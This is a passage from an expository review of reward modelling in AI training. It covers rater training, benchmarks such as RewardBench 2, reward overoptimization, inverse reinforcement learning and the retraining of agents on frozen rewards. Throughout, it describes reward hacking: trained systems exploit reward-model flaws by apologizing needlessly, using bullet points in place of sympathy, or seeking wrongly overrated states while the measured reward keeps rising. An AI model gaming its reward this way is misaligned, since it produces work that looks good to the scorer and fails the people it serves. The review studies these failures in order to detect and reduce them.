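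On the other hand, trained judges may report the rule instead of their preferences. In the main training experiment, the researchers asked trainees which path had the highest score so far, or the highest possible final score, not which one they preferred. Someone can answer such a question correctly while preferring the other path, and many apparently did. When asked how often they agreed with the rule, on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), those trained in partial return gave an average of 4.2 and those trained in regret 6.3. The averages in the space game were 4.8 and 6.6. People therefore agreed less with partial return, the rule that carried over to the new game.

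If raters are trained to follow a rule that leaves out something they care about, their answers will leave it out too, and more data will not fix this. Accuracy on unseen comparisons may not reveal the omission. If the same trained raters supply both the fitting and test data, accuracy can rise because their answers have become more consistent, even if the model describes their preferences less well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could detect such problems because they knew the true rewards, which developers of real systems don't know.

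Training raters is easiest to defend when it helps them apply a standard they already accept. Teaching people to judge by regret came close to this in the vehicle game, while teaching them to judge by partial return often required them to ignore where a path was leading. A developer can ask raters whether they agree with a rule before adopting it, and can keep a second group untrained. If a model fitted to the trained raters' picks also predicts which responses the untrained raters prefer, it has learned more than the rule. If it predicts those preferences less accurately than a model fitted to untrained raters' picks, the training has probably led raters to disregard something people care about.

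## Reward models used to train behaviour

Developers mostly fit a reward model to train another system with it, and this training moves the system's responses away from those the raters compared. The reward model's scores therefore shape the responses it has to score next. McFadden's team also had to predict choices about something new when BART opened, but their forecast did not affect the design of the trains.

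### How training magnifies a rare error

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The system being trained learned to keep apologizing, and training collapsed.

A reward model that favours a rare feature raters dislike can still do well on held-out comparisons. Suppose that 2% of a system's responses contain a needless apology, that raters dislike these apologies, and that the reward model scores such responses 3 points higher than the rest. Only about 4% of random pairs contain exactly one response with an apology. Even if the model gets all of these pairs wrong, its accuracy falls by about 4 percentage points.

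Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original system. If training finds the best balance between score and penalty, the result follows a simple formula, which *CriticHack* (2026) uses to predict which outcomes of a robot's behaviour training will amplify:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β).

Here r is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, responses with apologies get e³, or about 20, times as much weight, and their share rises from 2% to 29%. With β = 0.5 it rises to 89%, so a fault that lowered the test result by at most 4 points now affects most of what the system writes. A developer can look for such faults before training by drawing many responses from the original system and reading the ones the formula weights most heavily.

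Reward models can be less accurate on the high-scoring responses that training favours. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Bai and colleagues in which a reward model predicted people's preferences between two responses less well when it scored both highly.

### Choosing the best of N, and reinforcement learning

The gentlest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which leaves the system unchanged. The system writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This makes any particular response at most N times as likely as before. If the system writes something once in a million responses, best-of-16 selection will produce it at most 16 times in a million.

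Reinforcement learning changes the system itself in many small steps, each starting from the last, so a response that the original system almost never wrote can become the trained system's usual one.

Researchers measure how far the new system is from the original by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability/old probability) over the new system's responses. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-N selection it equals ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 responses and only 10 for 60,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N selection to achieve the same improvement. Without a penalty on divergence, the divergence from reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

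"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns against comparing reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling by KL divergence alone, because a small, well-aimed change to a model can matter more than a large, irrelevant one. The two methods' results looked much more alike when compared at equal reward-model scores.

### RewardBench 2

Hu and colleagues found that RewardBench overlapped with the training data of two reward models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unpublished questions people had asked a chatbot, and the researchers checked that the prompts did not overlap with twenty common tests of language models. The responses come mostly from a pool of 20 models. In five of the six domains, the reward model has to score one right response above three wrong ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the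 time. The last column of the table gives the scores of the leading model, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model.

| Domain | Prompts | What counts as right | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors, according to two language models | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | Correct answer, checked by hand | 77.6 |
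| Safety | 450 | Refuses or complies as a written standard requires | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked, not an altered version | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Every correct answer scores above every wrong one | 81.2 |

The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, 84.1 for this model. The ties domain uses questions with several good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It also tests whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. The size of these gaps affects reinforcement learning, but ordinary accuracy doesn't measure it. A system trained with a reward model that scores "red" far above "green" will learn to say "red" every time.

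Models that led the first RewardBench scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2. Part of the drop comes from the format, which requires a model to score the correct response above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that is right about 90% of pairs would do this only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. The rest of the drop may be because the questions are harder, or because earlier developers tuned their models to the old test. Malik and colleagues suspect some tuning because scores on the two tests agreed less closely for other developers' models than for their own.

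RewardBench 2 uses questions with right answers to avoid prescribing subjective preferences. It is therefore better evidence of whether a reward model can identify good work than of whether it can predict what people want when they disagree. In Zhou and Li's test, where the right response depended on the style the prompt called for, a Skywork model of the same size and series identified that response only 49% of the time.

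Malik and colleagues first tested whether the RewardBench 2 score is useful by trying 113 reward models in best-of-16 selection. A language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, and each reward model picked one. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. The researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak language model, because stronger ones gave so many correct answers that it mattered little which one was picked. The correlation may therefore be lower for developers whose models are already good.

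They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model by reinforcement learning. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table groups the reward models by how closely they matched that model.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from the Tulu family, familiar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
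| 3 of the same kind, deliberately spoiled | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 2 from the Tulu family, other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three Llama reward models had the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and made the best selections, but training the system with them gave worse results than training it with a matching reward model that scored only 49.8. The highest-scoring Llama model improved the system by just 0.4 points. Excluding the spoiled models, a reward model's RewardBench 2 score correlates with its results at about 0.66 for selection and −0.72 for reinforcement learning. The negative correlation depends on which models the researchers included. Within the matching group, reinforcement learning gave almost the same result whatever the reward model's score.

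A low score is a good reason to reject a reward model, but a high score is not enough reason to choose it for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found the same weakness in the other benchmarks they compared. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring model's recipe to their own system instead of using the finished model.

It isn't clear why lineage matters so much, even though Tulu and Llama Instruct descend from the same base model. Reward models give slightly higher scores to responses by the model they were built on, which may be part of the explanation, but the researchers did not test this. Their evidence on lineage comes from only one trained system and three mismatched reward models. Because they report the best stage of each training run, their figures could hide a later decline.

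### Why equal accuracy can lead to different results

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, for instance, RRM-32B scored 88.5 and Qwen3-14B scored 87.9. Training the same system with Qwen3-14B steadily improved it, while training it with RRM-32B made it collapse, even though the reward rose steadily in both runs.

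The reward models RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B write out their reasons before giving a verdict, so Lai and colleagues could check whether the reasons were sound. In one example, a model correctly preferred a sympathetic reply to somebody whose presentation had gone badly, but only because the reply used bullet points. A system trained on such verdicts may learn to use bullet points without learning to be sympathetic. On RewardBench 2, the reasons did not match a reference explanation in 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's.

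This comparison alone doesn't establish that bad reasons caused the collapse. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the system it trained, Qwen3-8B, so lineage may have helped. Better evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves, starting from the same base model and rewarding either correct verdicts alone or correct verdicts with sound reasons. The second kind trained better systems. (A single language model both wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches, though the researchers checked its judgments against people's.)

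Some errors in a reward model can help training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified form of reinforcement learning in which the push towards a response equals the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a system gives a good answer worth 1 1% of the time, a mediocre answer worth 0.5 30% of the time, and a bad answer worth 0 the rest of the time.

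1. The average reward is 0.16. The push towards the good answer is 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.008, and the push towards the mediocre one is 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.10. Training at first mostly teaches mediocrity.
2. Now let the reward model wrongly give the mediocre answer 0. The average falls to 0.01. The push towards the good answer is 0.0099, and training moves away from the mediocre one.

A ranking test would count the second reward model as less accurate. Shang and colleagues prove that mediocre answers can stall this kind of training for an arbitrarily long time. They also show that errors about very unlikely responses matter little if training is not too long. When they adjusted ranking accuracy to weight errors by the harm they do, the new measures usually agreed better with the results of training, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. A benchmark that ignores the starting system omits a factor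 that affects the result, as Malik and colleagues found with lineage.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) builds its comparisons around the preferences of particular users. It reports a much higher correlation with results in both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning than other benchmarks achieve.

### How the true score rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues studied what happens as optimization against a reward model continues. Asking people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they fitted smaller reward models to most of these. They could then optimize against a small model and check the "true" score from the large one at any point.

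The true score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas describe the true score:

best-of-N selection: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β·ln d).

In these formulas, α describes the early gains and β how quickly they shrink. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score under best-of-N selection peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. At 60,000 responses, the score is still 1.16. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion responses, so in practice best-of-N selection rarely goes far past the peak, but reinforcement learning is not limited in this way.

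The researchers found the best-of-N formula from data on up to 1,000 responses, and it held when they tested it on up to 60,000. This was a proper test under the generalization criterion because they had fixed the formula beforehand.

Random noise in the reward model cannot easily explain the fall. If the noise is bell-shaped and varies as much as true quality does, each extra point of score still brings half a point of quality. For quality to drop, the relation between score and quality has to change. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers may be better throughout the rated data, so the reward model learns to score them higher, and training then lengthens answers past the point where length helps.

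Larger reward models and more comparisons made the decline milder. A penalty on divergence did not improve the true score at any given divergence. It only made training settle sooner, as stopping early would have, though the researchers thought this might depend on their settings. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits the penalty with preventing extreme overoptimization by keeping the system near the reward model's training data. Both findings can be right, since stopping early also prevents extreme overoptimization.

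Later studies have found the same rise and fall in the true score elsewhere. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a result that this pattern is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-N selection. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions unlike those used in training, the stand-in for the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score used as the reward climbed to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

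Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K)).

The argument assumes that each response's quality is drawn independently from a bell curve. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and give no information about the others, so a developer can at best find the best of those 2M. The quality of the best draw grows roughly in proportion to √(ln M), which increases by a factor of only 1.4 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A developer should therefore let a system move further from its starting point only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

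The assumption of independence is odd for a reward model, which is meant to judge responses nobody has compared by their resemblance to others. The rule still fitted well in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter stand-in. For the smallest reward models, it explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the two are barely distinguishable on this data, but both fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or its square root. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N selection and a reweighting of existing responses, but did not train a system or use human judgments.

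These studies all use a stand-in for people's true preferences, so they can only measure how far one scoring system differs from another. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't measure a second gap, between what raters mark as better and what they actually want. If raters prefer confident wrong answers, the stand-in also scores those answers higher, and its score can keep rising as the advice gets worse.

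The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons of the trained system's responses, refit the reward model and continue training. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, covering a distance d in k rounds instead of one adds β·d·ln k to the true score. They calculated this gain from simplifying assumptions and expect the result to fail once the rounds become very short.

### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

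A developer can also infer a reward function by watching somebody perform a task, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Its appeal is that the inferred function might still apply in new circumstances. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeats computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a reward function transfers better than a record of behaviour, because even a slight change in the environment can make copied actions useless.

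But the behaviour may fit several reward functions. For example, suppose a red button always takes a woman to a warm room, a blue button always takes her to a cold one, and she presses red every time. A reward for being in the warm room and a reward for pressing the red button explain her choices equally well. Their predictions differ only if the buttons' wires are swapped and she knows it. She would then press blue under the first reward function and red under the second.

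| Reward function | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for being in the warm room | Press red | Press blue |
| 1 for pressing the red button | Press red | Press red |

Watching her for longer in the original house cannot show which reward function is right, and a robot that acts for her on the second would leave her in the cold. This ambiguity is narrower than the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because here we assume she pursues her reward competently.

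In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), researchers fitted a reward function directly to the true rewards in a simple grid game, which were 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. It reproduced them closely. In a second game with the same reward, the fitted function gave about 0 when the agent reached a goal, and would have sent the agent to an object that destroys goals.

One solution is to restrict what a reward can depend on. In 2018, Fu and colleagues introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which can learn rewards that depend only on the state, such as which room the woman is in. Such a reward cannot include a fondness for red buttons. Their aim was a "disentangled" reward, which *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as one that leads to the same optimal behaviour as the true reward under every set of dynamics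 considered. The dynamics are the rules by which actions lead to new states, such as the wiring of the buttons. The method is guaranteed to learn a disentangled reward only if the true reward also depends only on the state and the original dynamics satisfy a further condition. If the woman likes red buttons, the method will learn the wrong reward. In simulated control tasks, *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used rewards learned in this way to train new agents after a change in dynamics, without new demonstrations.

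Without such restrictions, one environment is generally not enough. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumptions about how people act, a reward learned under one set of dynamics is not guaranteed to produce the right behaviour under another. The same holds for a change in the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. A learned reward may contain bonuses and deductions that cancel out at the demonstrator's discount factor but not at another.

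Another solution is to watch the person in a second environment. One press by the woman after the electrician's visit would settle the question about her, but watching her after the rooms were repainted would teach us nothing. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can guarantee that the recovered reward transfers to any other dynamics. Under suitable conditions, demonstrations under one set can guarantee transfer to small changes in those dynamics.

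Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a way to choose the environments. Their method first collects demonstrations in each available environment until its estimate is reliable. It then picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in any of the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, however many environments there are. In other environments, some error may remain permanently. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

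The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the analyst already knows. It also assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally apart from random variation, and that the analyst knows how large this variation is, which amounts to knowing T in the logistic choice rule. The guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the demonstrator falls short of this ideal. These assumptions may be reasonable for a robot arm with an expert operator, but earlier studies give good reason to doubt all of them for a household choosing insurance.

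### Training a new agent on the learned reward

Researchers who learn a reward from comparisons during training usually judge it by the agent trained alongside it. McKinney and colleagues argue that this can hide a bad reward function. They froze each learned reward, trained a new agent on it from a random start, and measured the new agent's performance by the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues had done this in Atari games in 2018, but described it in only half a page.

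McKinney and colleagues first used HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal. Simulated raters chose between clips of behaviour by the logistic rule, so human inconsistency could not affect the results. The researchers varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of comparisons, from a total of 1 million steps to 8 million, and kept the number of comparisons the same. When the original agent practised more, it did better but the new agents did worse.

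The comparisons suggest this happens because an agent that practises a lot soon runs well, so nearly all its clips show good running and the reward model learns little about how to get from bad running to good. The original agent no longer needs that guidance, but a new agent does because it starts by flailing about.

A second environment had two rooms, with a reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely went outside it, and the reward models sometimes scored places there far too highly. Some new agents trained on these models sought out those places and got almost no reward, while about as many others did much better than the originals. When the researchers averaged five separately fitted reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The five models seldom overrated the same places, so averaging lowered the mistaken scores.

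Both environments are simple, and the effect of longer practice did not appear in the small grid environments. McKinney and colleagues don't claim that averaging or shorter practice would solve the problem in larger systems, but their objection to the usual evaluation still holds. If a reward function works only for the agent trained alongside it, the method has learned a behaviour but may not have learned its purpose.

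*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the test on reward functions it had repaired using feedback. New agents trained on them did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose simulation, performance got worse when training lasted much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training new agents for the same number of steps as the repair used. This is sensible for an identical agent, but a developer who wants to train a stronger one has to test the reward again.
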